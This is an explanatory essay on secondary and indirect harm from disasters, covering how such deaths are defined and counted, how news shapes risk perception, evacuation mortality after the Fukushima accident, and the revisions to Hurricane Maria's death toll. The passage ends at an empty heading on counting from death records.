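# Secondary harm from disasters, and how news of rare threats shapes support for prevention

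## Direct harm, secondary harm and panic: what the terms mean

Secondary harm is the death and loss that a disaster causes through people's responses to it or through the services it interrupts. Many writers call it indirect harm. Direct harm is the death, injury and destruction caused by the physical event itself, through wind, water, fire, shaking or radiation. A roof that falls in an earthquake and crushes someone does direct harm. If a patient across town dies because the power failed and her ventilator stopped, that is secondary harm, and so is a fatal car crash during the evacuation. Secondary harm can exceed direct harm, and it can occur even when the threat never arrives.

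Epidemiologists, economists and sociologists have all studied secondary harm from disasters, using different vocabularies. Researchers have also studied a related question, how news of rare threats affects the public's willingness to pay for prevention. Imprecise terms cause problems in both subjects, and "panic" causes the most.

CDC (2026), the US public health agency, gives the people who certify deaths after hurricanes a rule for separating direct from secondary harm. They ask, but for the storm, "would the person have died when they did?" If not, they attribute the death to the hurricane. They count it as indirect if it came from unsafe or unhealthy conditions that the storm created, such as a power cut, or from a consequence of those conditions, such as an evacuation.

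### Five routes to secondary harm

The routes are protective action that itself injures, interrupted services, rumour and violence, avoidance, and official overreaction.

Protective action can injure people even when it is sensible. CDC's *Determining and Completing Certificates for Disaster-Related Deaths* (2024) lists evacuation, disaster preparation and cleanup among the circumstances that certifiers should look for. Precautions taken by institutions can also cause harm. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) point out in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that these are by far the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

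Interrupted services kill even when no one is afraid or makes a mistake. NORC's *Why counting disaster deaths is complicated* gives the example of people who cannot get to dialysis because the road is impassable or the clinic has closed. Rumours, by contrast, cause harm when armed neighbours act on false stories about looters or poisoners, as they did in Tokyo in 1923.

Avoidance means staying away from a place, a product or a service. It can cause financial losses. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25% regardless of who made it, so rival French producers lost sales too. Avoidance can also harm health, as when parents who feared an unsubstantiated link between the MMR vaccine and autism left their children unprotected against measles.

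Official overreaction covers closures, bans and uses of force that go well beyond what the danger calls for. Its best-known form is elite panic, in which officials do harm by acting on their expectation that the public will panic or riot. In practice, the routes to secondary harm overlap. *Chalara and the Social Amplification of Risk* (Pidgeon and Barnett, 2013) recounts that during Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, the government advised people not to visit affected areas, and rural tourism fell sharply. The loss came from people staying away, but they did so after official advice that may have been a reasonable way to contain an animal disease.

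### What counts as panic

A chapter in *The First 72 Hours*, a book on disaster preparedness, criticizes the use of the word "panic" for virtually any fear, flight or uncoordinated activity. Scholars have not agreed on a definition either. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, sorts their definitions into two families. One equates panic with extreme and groundless fear. The other defines it as flight in which people set aside even the strongest social norms, to the point where parents abandon young children. On this view, panic also requires some hope of escape, so miners who see no way out of a collapsed pit do not panic.

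For judging disasters, it is more useful to define panic by conduct than by feeling, because witnesses can report actions much more reliably than emotions. By this definition, panic is fleeing or otherwise protecting oneself without regard for others or for whether it helps.

Suppose a man wakes to smoke in his flat, grabs his daughter, bangs on the neighbour's door and runs down the stairs. He is terrified, but he isn't panicking, because running works and he helps others escape. It would be panic if he shoved the neighbour aside on the landing, or jumped from a third-floor window when the stairs were clear.

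Making a mistaken decision isn't panic either. A family that leaves home on official advice, when staying indoors would have been safer, still left because leaving seemed likely to help. Quarantelli makes a similar point about the label "irrational", noting that researchers who reconstruct a fire from the occupants' point of view usually find that their actions made sense given what they knew. A large toll of secondary harm is therefore not evidence of panic, which is rare in disasters, according to the sociologist Clarke (2002).

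### Three ways of counting

In *individual certification*, a doctor, coroner or committee looks at the circumstances of each death and decides whether the disaster caused it. In Japan, local committees certify "disaster-related deaths", a legal category rather than a medical one. Certification provides names and causes, but the results depend on the definition and on what the certifier knows. NORC notes that an examiner who accepts only drownings and blows from debris will undercount.

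*Excess mortality* is the number of deaths in a period, whatever their cause, minus the number expected without the disaster. Analysts used this measure after Hurricane Maria in 2017. It includes deaths that no doctor connected with the event, but cannot identify them. It also combines direct and secondary deaths, and subtracts any deaths the disaster prevented, for instance because fewer people were driving.

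*Economic modelling* measures harm in money. *Economic loss*, from the UN's disaster agency (UNDRR), defines direct economic loss as the value of destroyed physical assets and indirect loss as the resulting decline in value added. Economists estimate indirect loss by modelling the economy with and without the disaster and comparing the two. Part of the difference is business interruption, the output lost because firms cannot operate, even if their own property is undamaged. Part may be behavioural loss, which occurs when changed perceptions keep customers, workers or investors away. The estimate depends heavily on the area the modeller includes. If a tourist switches from one coast to another in the same country, the first town loses the spending but the country does not.

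The ratio of secondary to direct harm depends on the period over which deaths are counted. In an invented example, a storm kills 20 people outright in a town where about 100 people die in a normal month. In the four months that begin with the storm, total deaths are 140, 120, 110 and 90. Over the first month the excess is 40, of which 20 are direct deaths and 20 are secondary, a ratio of 1. Over three months the excess is 70, so there are 50 secondary deaths and the ratio is 2.5. Over all four months the excess is 60 and the ratio falls to 2, perhaps because some frail people who would have died in the fourth month had already died.

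Analysts can also disagree about the baseline. One averages recent years and gets 100 expected deaths a month. Another uses 95 because families moved away after the storm. A third uses 110 because a bad flu season had begun.

| Expected deaths per month | Ratio after one month | After three months | After four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 110 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

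Every cell uses the same death records, so a ratio is nearly meaningless without its period and baseline. The ratio also becomes enormous when there are very few direct deaths, and is undefined when there are none. Deaths also differ in how much life is lost. To compare a frail patient who dies some weeks early with a child who drowns, analysts use loss of life expectancy, the average lifetime lost to a risk.

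### How news may shape the response

Most people have no direct experience of rare hazards and learn about them from the media and each other. Four ideas describe what may happen next.

*Availability* is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) stress that this usually works, because frequent events are easier to recall. It misleads when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first position for most of them, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter.

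News could have the same effect on judgements of danger. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. Kasperson and colleagues add that people's estimates of the main causes of death track the amount of coverage each receives. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because murder interests editors and readers alike. Evidence that follows changes over time is a little stronger. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* cites work by Frewer, Miles and Marsh on genetically modified food, in which perceived risk rose with a burst of coverage and appeared to subside as the coverage did. Perceived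 benefits stayed low for at least a year.

The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *Perception of Risk* (1987), used the term *dread risk* for hazards that feel uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and that people fear more than the expected number of deaths would suggest. An overlapping British Department of Health list of "fright factors", which Pidgeon and Barnett reproduce, covers features that make risks more worrying, such as being involuntary, man-made, novel or poorly understood by science. The extra worry is sometimes reasonable, as when a small reactor accident alarms people more than a deadly train wreck because it suggests that nobody understands the reactor and that worse may follow. Kasperson and colleagues, following Slovic, call this kind of warning an event's signal value.

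*Probability neglect* is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for focusing on how bad an outcome would be and paying little attention to how unlikely it is. Someone might refuse a glass of water just as firmly at a one-in-a-million chance of poison as at one in a thousand. Better statistics can correct a wrong estimate caused by availability, but they do little for someone who knows the right probability and gives it little weight.

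*Social amplification of risk* is a broader framework that includes the other ideas. In the 1988 paper, scientists, agencies, news media, campaigners and friends all act as "stations" that receive signals about a hazard, strengthen or weaken them, and pass them on. A large volume of information, open dispute between experts, dramatic presentation and loaded symbols can each amplify a risk. People's responses then have further effects, which spread to other firms, places and technologies. Three Mile Island is the standard example. The paper considered it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation released, but the accident devastated the utility and brought stricter regulation and wider opposition to nuclear power. The same process can also reduce concern about a hazard, and the paper's examples of hazards that get too little concern include smoking and indoor radon.

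Calling a response "too little" or "amplified" seems to presuppose a correct level of concern, presumably that of the experts. Busby and Onggo (2012), in *Managing the social amplification of risk*, trace this objection to early critics of the framework and argue that in many outbreaks of animal disease the experts disagree or are mistaken. In their own small set of interviews and focus groups, some participants thought the media had exaggerated bird flu, while others, especially virologists, thought the media had played it down.

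The framework's defenders reply that it never needed a correct level. The 1988 paper denies that there is a "true" risk and a "distorted" one. But Pidgeon and Barnett, who are sympathetic, concede that the metaphor suggests this distinction when people use it carelessly. Busby and Onggo go further and treat amplification as a judgement that one group makes about another. This answers the objection, but people can then no longer use the concept to say that a response was excessive.

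For deaths, at least, we can avoid this problem by asking only whether a response caused more deaths than it prevented. The answer depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which may be very uncertain, but it doesn't require deciding how worried people should have been.

### Attention, fear, behaviour and support

Researchers and journalists often treat one kind of reaction to a threat as proof of another. Attention is how much people read or talk about the threat or watch coverage of it. Fear is how frightened they feel. Protective behaviour is what they do for their own safety. Support for a preventive programme is willingness to back public spending or rules put in place before a threat arrives to stop it or reduce its damage.

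A Swedish radio station broadcast a fictional news report of a nuclear accident, with radioactive clouds drifting over the south of the country. Within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. The broadcast did get a lot of attention, but the panic was almost entirely a media creation. A systematic survey later found that under 10% of the audience had believed the broadcast at all and under 1% had acted on it. According to Quarantelli's account, nobody had fled.

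Support for prevention is even harder to infer from headlines. Before 2010, research in Britain found little public awareness of tree diseases and little willingness to pay for controlling them. In late 2012, a fungus that kills ash trees was found in British woodland, and newspapers wrote of catastrophe. The government banned imports of ash saplings and convened its crisis committee. But Pidgeon and Barnett, reviewing the episode in May 2013, had only informal evidence that public concern had risen, and they warned against treating press coverage as a measure of public belief. A person can also favour a flood barrier without feeling afraid, or fear a flood but vote against the barrier because of its cost.

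False alarms are warnings of events that do not happen, whether or not the warning was reasonable when given, and they may affect all four reactions differently. Real disasters sometimes produce lasting prevention. The 1911 Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire in New York killed 146 workers, and public outrage prompted reform of the city's fire and workplace safety rules before it subsided. Pidgeon and Barnett, drawing on the political scientist John Kingdon, add that openings for reform are often brief, and that effective change often depends on somebody having a workable proposal ready before the crisis begins.

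## Fukushima, 2011: deaths from evacuation and the risk from radiation

The earthquake that struck north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from outside power. The tsunami then knocked out its emergency generators, and three reactors lost their cooling. Hydrogen explosions damaged reactor buildings on 12, 14 and 15 March, and a large amount of radioactive material escaped. No one died of acute radiation sickness. Fukushima Prefecture's *ふくしま復興のあゆみ* (2026), a progress report on reconstruction, lists 2,351 disaster-related deaths up to May 2026, more than half of the prefecture's deaths from the earthquake, tsunami and accident.

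The government soon ordered everyone within 20 km of the plant to leave. It told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors, though they could leave if they wished. On 22 April it also ordered people farther away to leave if they stood to receive an extra 20 millisieverts (mSv) or more in a year. The millisievert measures radiation dose by its likely harm to the body. More than 160,000 people eventually left their homes, and shoppers and tourists avoided the prefecture.

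Minamisoma, a coastal city north of the plant and between 11 and 38 km from it, fell under several of these rules at once. Its eight nursing homes were all in the outer ring, where officials advised people to shelter, but all eight evacuated within two weeks. Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, attribute this to growing fear of radiation and to disrupted supplies of food, petrol and medicine. The official orders had contributed to the shortages by disrupting hospitals, clinics and welfare services. The evacuations don't look like panic, since the homes took all their residents with them and, with medicines running out, had some reason to think that leaving would help.

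### Deaths during and after the moves

Hospitals inside the 20 km zone had to move everyone, and no plans existed for a release of this size. In *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* (Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues, 2026), the surgeon Toyoaki Sawano counts 43 patients from three hospitals who died immediately after evacuation and 17 more who died within three months. *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals near the Fukushima Daiichi* (Igarashi, Tagami and colleagues, 2018) mentions one transfer from a hospital to a high-school gymnasium in which about 50 patients died on the way or soon after they arrived. Some deaths are probably included in both counts.

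Igarashi and colleagues followed patients whose transfer went much better. Aizu Chuo Hospital, about 100 km west of the plant, took in 97 people from ten hospitals between 15 and 26 March. Their median age was 86, and 61 of them could not take food by mouth. Staff received patient lists by fax in advance and had a set route from triage tent to ward, with blood tests and X-rays on the way. Nobody died or got worse during the transfer, although some patients travelled lying across the seats of tourist buses and one arrived with no records, only her name written on her forearm in marker pen.

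By the end of the year, though, 41 of the 86 patients whom the researchers could trace had died. It is hard to know how many would have died anyway, because there was no comparison group of similar patients who stayed put, and people this frail die at a high rate in any nine months. Most of them had also stopped in at least one other place before reaching the hospital, so the weakest may already have died. Still, a count that ended when the patients arrived at the hospital would have recorded no deaths.

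### How much mortality rose in the nursing homes

Nomura and colleagues could make a firmer comparison because they knew how often residents died before the disaster. They collected the records of 715 people who had lived in five of Minamisoma's homes during the previous five years, 328 of whom were there on the day of the earthquake. They then divided deaths by person-years, the sum of the years each resident was followed. The homes had about 15 deaths per 100 person-years before the earthquake and about 40 afterwards, with follow-up in most homes to about the end of 2011. The ratio was 2.68 (95% confidence interval 2.04 to 3.49). After the earthquake, 75 residents died, compared with about 28 expected at the old rate.

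The homes differed a great deal.

| Home | Death rate after ÷ before | Food and heating before leaving | Government help with the move | Average number of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.78 | Poor food, no heating | No | 2.9 |
| 2 | 3.01 | Poor food, no heating | No | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1.63 | Good food, heating | No | 3.1 |
| 4 | 3.93 | Good food, heating | Yes | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.98 | Good food, heating | Yes | 1.0 |

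Home 5 moved its residents once, in suitable vehicles and with official help, and its death rate did not rise. Homes 1, 2 and 3 left without help for unprepared places at least 300 km away, where residents slept on thin floor mattresses and medical supplies stopped for three days. Preparation alone does not explain the differences, because home 4 had help, heating and good vehicles but did worst of all. Its residents had been in and out of hospital even before the disaster, and its president thought the journey had been harder on them. Home 5 was a rehabilitation facility with its own medical service.

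Evacuation distance made no measurable difference to mortality. Mortality was about twice as high after the first move as after later ones, though this may be partly because the people who survived the first were hardier. A larger problem is that every home in the study evacuated, so Nomura and colleagues could not separate the effect of moving from that of living through the earthquake.

### Weighing evacuation against radiation

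Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher*, added the missing comparison with homes that did not evacuate. They compared three of the same homes, which had 191 residents, with two homes in the neighbouring city of Soma that stayed open, which had 198. After adjusting for age, sex and care needs, they fitted straight lines to the share of residents still alive, one for the period before the disaster and one for the 90 days after it. The slope of each line gives the share of residents who died per day.

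In Minamisoma, the death rate rose eightfold, from 0.29 to 2.38 deaths a day per 1,000 residents. In Soma, where the homes did not evacuate, it rose much less, from 0.36 to 0.88, or about two and a half times. Murakami and colleagues attribute the rise in Soma to effects such as the shock of the disaster.

Eightfold is a much bigger rise than Nomura and colleagues found, partly because it covers 90 bad days instead of most of a year. Murakami and colleagues also used only homes 1, 2 and 4, which had the steepest increases, so their figures describe the homes where evacuation went worst. They gave ordinary reasons for leaving out the other two (one was outside the sheltering zone and one was the rehabilitation facility), and nothing suggests that they picked homes by result.

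Murakami and colleagues compared evacuation with radiation by loss of life expectancy, because evacuation can kill old people within weeks, while radiation may cause a cancer decades later. The average time lost is the area between two curves, one showing the share of residents who would have been alive on each day without the disaster and the other showing the share who were actually alive. They calculated it separately for 16 combinations of age, sex and care level. Women in their eighties with low or moderate care needs lost 53 days on average, for instance, and men over 90 with high needs lost 140.

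The loss across the 191 residents totals about 11,000 person-days (10,000 to 13,000), or an average of 58 days each. Most residents survived the three months, and those who died lost far more than 58 days. When Murakami and colleagues applied the Soma death rates to the same residents, they got 880 person-days, a little under five days each. The difference of about 53 days per resident reflects the evacuation and any other differences between the two cities.

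They estimated the harm from radiation using studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and considered three alternatives to leaving in March. In the first, the homes evacuate after 90 days, on 20 June, by which time many local hospitals were admitting patients again. Residents would have received about 0.4 mSv before leaving. In the other two, nobody leaves, and everyone receives either 20 or 100 mSv in the first year, the bottom and top of the range that the International Commission on Radiological Protection uses for emergencies. The total losses were 27 person-days for the delayed evacuation, 1,100 for 20 mSv and 5,800 for 100 mSv.

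These totals also include the homes' 184 staff, so dividing them by 191 would not give the loss per resident. Nearly all of the radiation loss falls on the staff, because they were much younger than the residents and had more years in which a cancer could develop.

| Scenario | Residents, person-days | Days per resident | Staff, person-days | Days per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid evacuation (evacuation deaths) | 11,000 | 58 | none observed | – |
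| Evacuation after 90 days (radiation only) | 1.7 | 0.01 | 26 | 0.14 |
| 20 mSv, no evacuation | 100 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5.4 |
| 100 mSv, no evacuation | 530 | 2.8 | 5,300 | 29 |

By leaving in March instead of June, the average resident lost 58 days of life expectancy and avoided a radiation risk equivalent to losing about 13 minutes. Even a dose of 100 mSv would have reduced each resident's life expectancy by less than three days. Extrapolating from the same figures suggests that radiation would have done as much damage as the move only at a dose of roughly 1,000 mSv. At that level people start to fall acutely ill, an effect that a cancer model leaves out.

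Murakami and colleagues also made assumptions that biased the comparison against their own finding. They counted only the first 90 days of raised mortality, and they assumed that nursing-home residents had the same life expectancy as other Japanese people their age. When they used a more realistic survival curve for one typical group, the estimated loss of life expectancy from radiation fell to about a tenth.

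However, the 27 person-days for the delayed evacuation cover only radiation. Murakami and colleagues list the deaths that waiting and then moving would have caused as "unknown". Some residents would surely have died during three months in a half-abandoned city, and others during the move in June. The difference between 11,000 and 27 is therefore not an estimate of what waiting would have saved.

### How Japan certifies disaster-related deaths

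Those studies cover a few hundred people. The main count for the whole disaster comes from a compensation scheme. Under a 1973 law, local governments pay condolence money to the families of people who die in a disaster, and since the 1995 Kobe earthquake they have also paid it for indirect deaths. The definition covers deaths from injuries that got worse or from illness caused by the physical strain of living as an evacuee.

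A bereaved family applies to the local government with an account of what happened and medical certificates that trace the person's decline. A committee decides whether the disaster caused the death. According to Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026), if the claim is approved, the family receives 5 million yen if the person was the main earner and 2.5 million otherwise. Japan has no national criteria for these decisions, and a government official told Jiji Press that fixed standards might make it harder to judge cases flexibly at the local level.

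The tally can be too low or too high. A death is investigated only if a relative applies, so the tally misses people without close family and those whose families give up on the paperwork. But Sawano notes that committees have certified some deaths without a medical evaluation, and a committee may well give a grieving family the benefit of the doubt if it knows the family will otherwise get nothing. Deciding whether to certify a death also gets harder with time, as an official from Tomioka, a town in the evacuation zone, admitted according to UPI (2013). An estimate of excess mortality, like those made after Hurricane Maria, would not depend on applications.

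Yoshimura, Sawano and colleagues (2024), in *Categorization of disaster-related deaths in Minamisoma city after the Fukushima nuclear disaster*, reviewed the files on 520 deaths certified as disaster-related. The average age at death was 82.7. About half of the people had been in a hospital or care facility when the earthquake struck, and all but 27 had evacuated, most of them more than once. Respiratory disease was the most common cause of death, followed by circulatory disease. Another 78 people died of cancer, and two committees might disagree about whether a disrupted year had hastened those deaths.

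### The totals, and a comparison with Noto

The Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026) reports that committees had certified 3,810 deaths as related to the 2011 disaster by the end of 2025. Adnkronos' *26,000 People Still Evacuated 15 Years after Tohoku Triple Disaster* (2026) gives the direct toll as 15,901 dead and 2,519 missing. Nationwide, there was therefore about one certified death for every five people directly killed or missing.

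Fukushima Prefecture accounts for 2,350 of the 3,810 certified disaster-related deaths, or 62%. Its disaster-related deaths overtook its direct deaths in late 2013, when UPI reported 1,605 disaster-related deaths and 1,603 direct ones. By May 2026 the prefecture had counted 4,182 deaths, of which 2,351 were disaster-related and 1,831 were others, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1. The 1,831 is higher than the 2013 count of direct deaths probably because it includes missing people whom families have since registered as dead. Outside Fukushima, there was roughly one certified disaster-related death for every eleven people dead or missing.

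Fukushima's certified deaths also came later than those in Miyagi, the prefecture to the north, which the tsunami hit hard. In Miyagi, 795 of 932 deaths happened within three months, compared with 719 of 2,350 in Fukushima. Fukushima had 939 deaths after the first year, and Miyagi had 24. Minamisoma and the eight towns and villages nearest the plant, where people had to evacuate, account for 2,053 of Fukushima's deaths. The most likely explanation is that tens of thousands of people spent years in temporary homes, away from their doctors and neighbours, though committees in Fukushima may also have been more willing to certify late deaths.

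Indirect deaths can outnumber direct ones without a nuclear accident or an overreaction to one. Nobody was evacuated because of radiation after the Noto Peninsula earthquake of 1 January 2024, yet within about a year committees had certified 276 indirect deaths against 228 direct ones, according to Bernama's *JAPAN SEES 5,400 DEATHS FROM POST-DISASTER FATIGUE, STRESS SINCE 1995* (2025). Indirect deaths had also exceeded direct ones after the Kumamoto earthquakes of 2016. By late November 2026 the Noto total, direct and indirect, had reached 761, according to Cedar News' *能登半島地震の災害関連死 石川県内で3人認定 死者761人に* (2026). If the direct toll is still 228, about 533 of those deaths were indirect, which gives a ratio of 2.3, well above Fukushima's. Much of the increase since early 2025 must come from committees working through applications, more than 200 of which they had received by then.

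Noto is a remote region with a very old population. Bernama lists long stays in shelters, cuts to power and water, and worse care in welfare and medical facilities among the causes of death. Only one of 22 designated shelters for people with care needs was working in the city of Wajima, according to the home-care doctor Hiroyuki Beniya in the symposium report by Matsumoto and colleagues. Egawa found in *Reducing the Indirect Disaster-Related Deaths* that 94% of those who had died by May 2025 were 70 or older, and that a third of the deaths arose in evacuation centres and another third in welfare facilities. The ratio is also high because the earthquake killed relatively few people outright, so the ratio alone is weak evidence about whether anyone made a bad decision.

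### Was the evacuation a mistake?

For frail residents of the outer ring, the hurried evacuation almost certainly did more harm than the radiation it spared them. The comparison of 58 days with 13 minutes makes it look like a terrible error, and Nomura and colleagues came close to that view, concluding that evacuating the elderly was not the best way to save lives. Murakami and colleagues had figures that made the evacuation look even worse, but they expressly declined to call the homes' decisions inappropriate. Their caution seems right, because the harm does not show that the homes should have stayed put, much less that the government should have left everyone where they were.

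The three homes were more than 20 km from the plant, in an area where exposure turned out to be low, so their experience doesn't show what would have happened closer in. Fukushima Prefecture estimated that 93.8% of about 467,000 people received external doses under 2 mSv in the first four months. But many of them had fled or sheltered, so the evacuation may be part of the reason the doses were low. In the symposium report, the radiation researcher Shogo Takahara models a release like the one from the plant's second reactor and finds that people within 30 km might receive more than 100 mSv. Staying indoors for two days would cut the first week's dose by about 60%.

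At 100 mSv, whether to evacuate depends on a person's age and health. In Murakami and colleagues' model, a woman of 20 loses 49 days of life expectancy and a woman of 80 loses less than a day and a half. Leaving makes sense for a healthy young family, who can drive away at little risk, but not for a bedridden 85-year-old unless the move is very well managed.

In mid-March, reactor buildings were still exploding, the reactors were out of control, and nobody knew what the doses would be. But elderly residents would have been better off staying even at 100 mSv, provided that someone had looked after them, so the uncertainty is a weaker defence of evacuating them than it seems. They could not stay without nursing assistants, some in their twenties, who had to decide whether to remain near a failing nuclear plant. For these young staff, 100 mSv was a serious risk.

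Care was also breaking down before anyone left. Homes 1 and 2 had no heating and poor food for most of a week in March. Matsumoto and colleagues describe hospitals under the sheltering order that ran so short of staff and supplies that they had to evacuate in an emergency, and patients died as a result. Staying past 19 March would therefore have meant disrupted care as well as slightly raised radiation. The Soma homes don't show what staying would have been like, because they lay outside the sheltering zone. Cold, hunger and missing medicines in Minamisoma probably account for some of the 53-day difference between the two cities. How much is unknown, but they don't account for all of it, since home 4 had heating and food and its residents still died at four times the usual rate.

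The tsunami also destroyed homes and clinics in Fukushima, so some certified deaths would have occurred without the nuclear accident, but it is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the total. If Fukushima had had the same ratio of certified to direct deaths as the other affected prefectures, it would have had about 160 certified deaths instead of 2,351. This calculation is crude, and different committees certified the deaths in Fukushima and in the other prefectures.

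The strongest evidence concerns how people moved. The worst losses came where homes lacked official help, decent vehicles and an arranged destination, although home 4 shows that having these did not guarantee survival. Murakami and colleagues also emphasize the "surprisingly large" room for making evacuation safer. If the government had been able to get fuel, medicine and relief staff into the outer ring for a few weeks, the homes would have had time to find beds before moving anyone. Better buses would not have prevented the 40% of Fukushima's certified deaths that occurred after the first year. Those deaths have more to do with how long people stayed away and how they lived in the meantime.

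### Dearer electricity after the reactors closed

The response to the accident also affected people who lived far from it. Japan's other reactors shut down, utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose, much more in some regions than in others. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used those differences to test whether higher prices had led to more deaths. They found that as prices rose, households used less electricity and more people died in very cold weather, presumably because they were heating their homes less. They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with about 28% of the population, and concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident.

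The mechanism is plausible, but the conclusion is open to objection. The estimate of 1,280 deaths is well below the 2,350 that committees in Fukushima have certified. Scaling it up to the whole country gives about 4,600, but this assumes that people elsewhere reacted to prices as people in the big cities did. The government and the utilities also urged everyone to save power after the accident, so some households would have turned the heating down even at the old price. The regions with the steepest price rises had relied most on nuclear power and may have differed from the rest in other ways. The estimate leaves out both the benefit of any second accident that the shutdown prevented and the deaths from the extra air pollution when fossil fuels replaced the reactors.

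## Hurricane Maria, 2017: deaths from interrupted services and how they are counted

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico, a US territory of about 3.3 million people, on 20 September 2017, two weeks after Hurricane Irma had also caused damage there. That December, the government's official death toll was 64. The following May, a household survey estimated 4,645 deaths, and in August the government adopted an estimate of 2,975.

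Most of the extra deaths from Hurricane Maria came in the weeks and months after the storm, while electricity, water, roads and medical care were failing. Few of the people who died faced a choice like the one in Minamisoma's nursing homes.

### Months without power

For *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households in early 2018. Households reported an average of 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without a mobile phone signal between the storm and the end of 2017, a period of a little over 100 days. In the most remote areas, 83% of households had no electricity for the whole period.

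Almost a third of households had trouble getting medical care. About 14% could not get medicine and nearly 10% could not run breathing equipment that needed electricity. Others found the clinic closed, the doctor gone or the road damaged. In the most remote areas, about 9% could not reach the emergency services by phone.

Each service failure made the others more dangerous. When a power cut stops an oxygen machine, the patient needs a hospital, but the phone may be dead, the road blocked and the hospital closed. Such deaths can happen without any panic, and calm neighbours can do little to prevent them.

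Relatives blamed about a third of the deaths after the storm on delayed or blocked medical care, and nearly a tenth on the hurricane directly. The researchers could not check these judgements. Remote areas also lost services for much longer, but their death rate was not clearly higher, which fits poorly with the explanation that interrupted services caused deaths. However, the survey found only 38 deaths after the storm, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

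*Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, a later George Washington University report commissioned by the island's governor, used death records and found that the risk of death rose in every social group. For most people the risk returned to normal or near normal within months, but in the poorest municipalities it was still about 50% above normal at the end of February 2018. Men over 65 also remained at higher risk throughout.

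### Why the first toll was 64

Puerto Rico, like Japan, judged deaths one at a time, but it applied a much narrower test. According to George Washington University, its conventions covered only deaths that the storm caused directly, such as by collapsing buildings, flying debris or drowning. The Institute of Forensic Sciences also had to confirm every case, so either the body had to be taken to the capital, San Juan, or an examiner had to go to the body.

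Most doctors had no formal training in completing death certificates. After the hurricane, the registry circulated the CDC's guidance on disaster deaths, and some doctors found it conflicted with what they had learned. Others were reluctant to name the hurricane as a cause because the judgement seemed subjective and they worried about legal liability.

The registry recorded the deaths, but took an average of 17 days instead of the usual 12. Its staff noticed that daily deaths were well above the normal 75 or so and went through the death certificates, but hardly any mentioned the hurricane.

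### Rebuilding the survey estimate

The government stopped sharing registry data in December 2017, so Kishore and colleagues had to find deaths by asking households. Of the 9,522 people in their sample, 18 had died in 2017 before the storm, and 38 between the storm and the end of the year.

To get an annual death rate, they took the 9,504 people who were alive when the storm arrived and multiplied by the fraction of a year that followed:

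38 ÷ (9,504 × 102/365) = 38 ÷ 2,656 person-years = 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people per year

Kishore and colleagues' baseline was the official death rate for the same months of 2016, about 8.8 per 1,000 per year. The difference is about 5.5 per 1,000 per year. Applying the unrounded difference to 3.03 million people for 102 days gives 4,645 excess deaths. They write that they used the official 2016 population of about 3.4 million, but that would give about 5,200. The published figures match the survey's own population estimate.

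At the 2016 death rate, about 23.4 of the people in the sample would have died in those 102 days. The survey found 38 deaths, 14.6 more than expected, and each death in the sample represents about 319 on the island.

Kishore and colleagues assumed that the number of deaths in a sample varies by chance according to a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. Its standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, which they estimated as √38, or about 6.2. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, or about 12 deaths. Multiplying by 319 to scale from the sample to the island gives a margin of about 3,850 deaths on either side of the central estimate, which produces the published interval of 793 to 8,498.

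Harvard FXB Center's *Hurricane Maria Mortality Study FAQ* (2018) describes 4,645 only as falling in the middle of the study's range. The researchers wrote the FAQ in response to news coverage, in which headlines presented the number as a death toll.

The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for bias. The survey missed people who had lived alone and died, because no one remained in their households to be interviewed. When the researchers adjusted for this and for household size, the estimate rose to 5,740 (1,506 to 9,889). The sample was also older than the population as a whole, which would raise the death rate with or without a hurricane.

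The 18 deaths before the storm are a bigger problem. Kane, in *Detailed Discussion*, calculates that they imply an annual rate of 2.6 per 1,000. The official rate was 8.3, which would have meant about 57 deaths. The researchers replied that they had known about the shortfall and had not used those months in any estimate. They added that correcting for people living alone raises the pre-storm rate to a believable 7.7.

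Kane replies that the same correction raises the rate after the storm to 18.2, which he considers impossible because it implies about 30,000 excess deaths. He seems to have applied the annual rate to a whole year. Over 102 days, it implies about 8,000 excess deaths, still far too many to fit the death records. Some families may also have misremembered when a relative died, and any earlier deaths they misdated to after the storm would have inflated the estimate.

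### Counting from the death records

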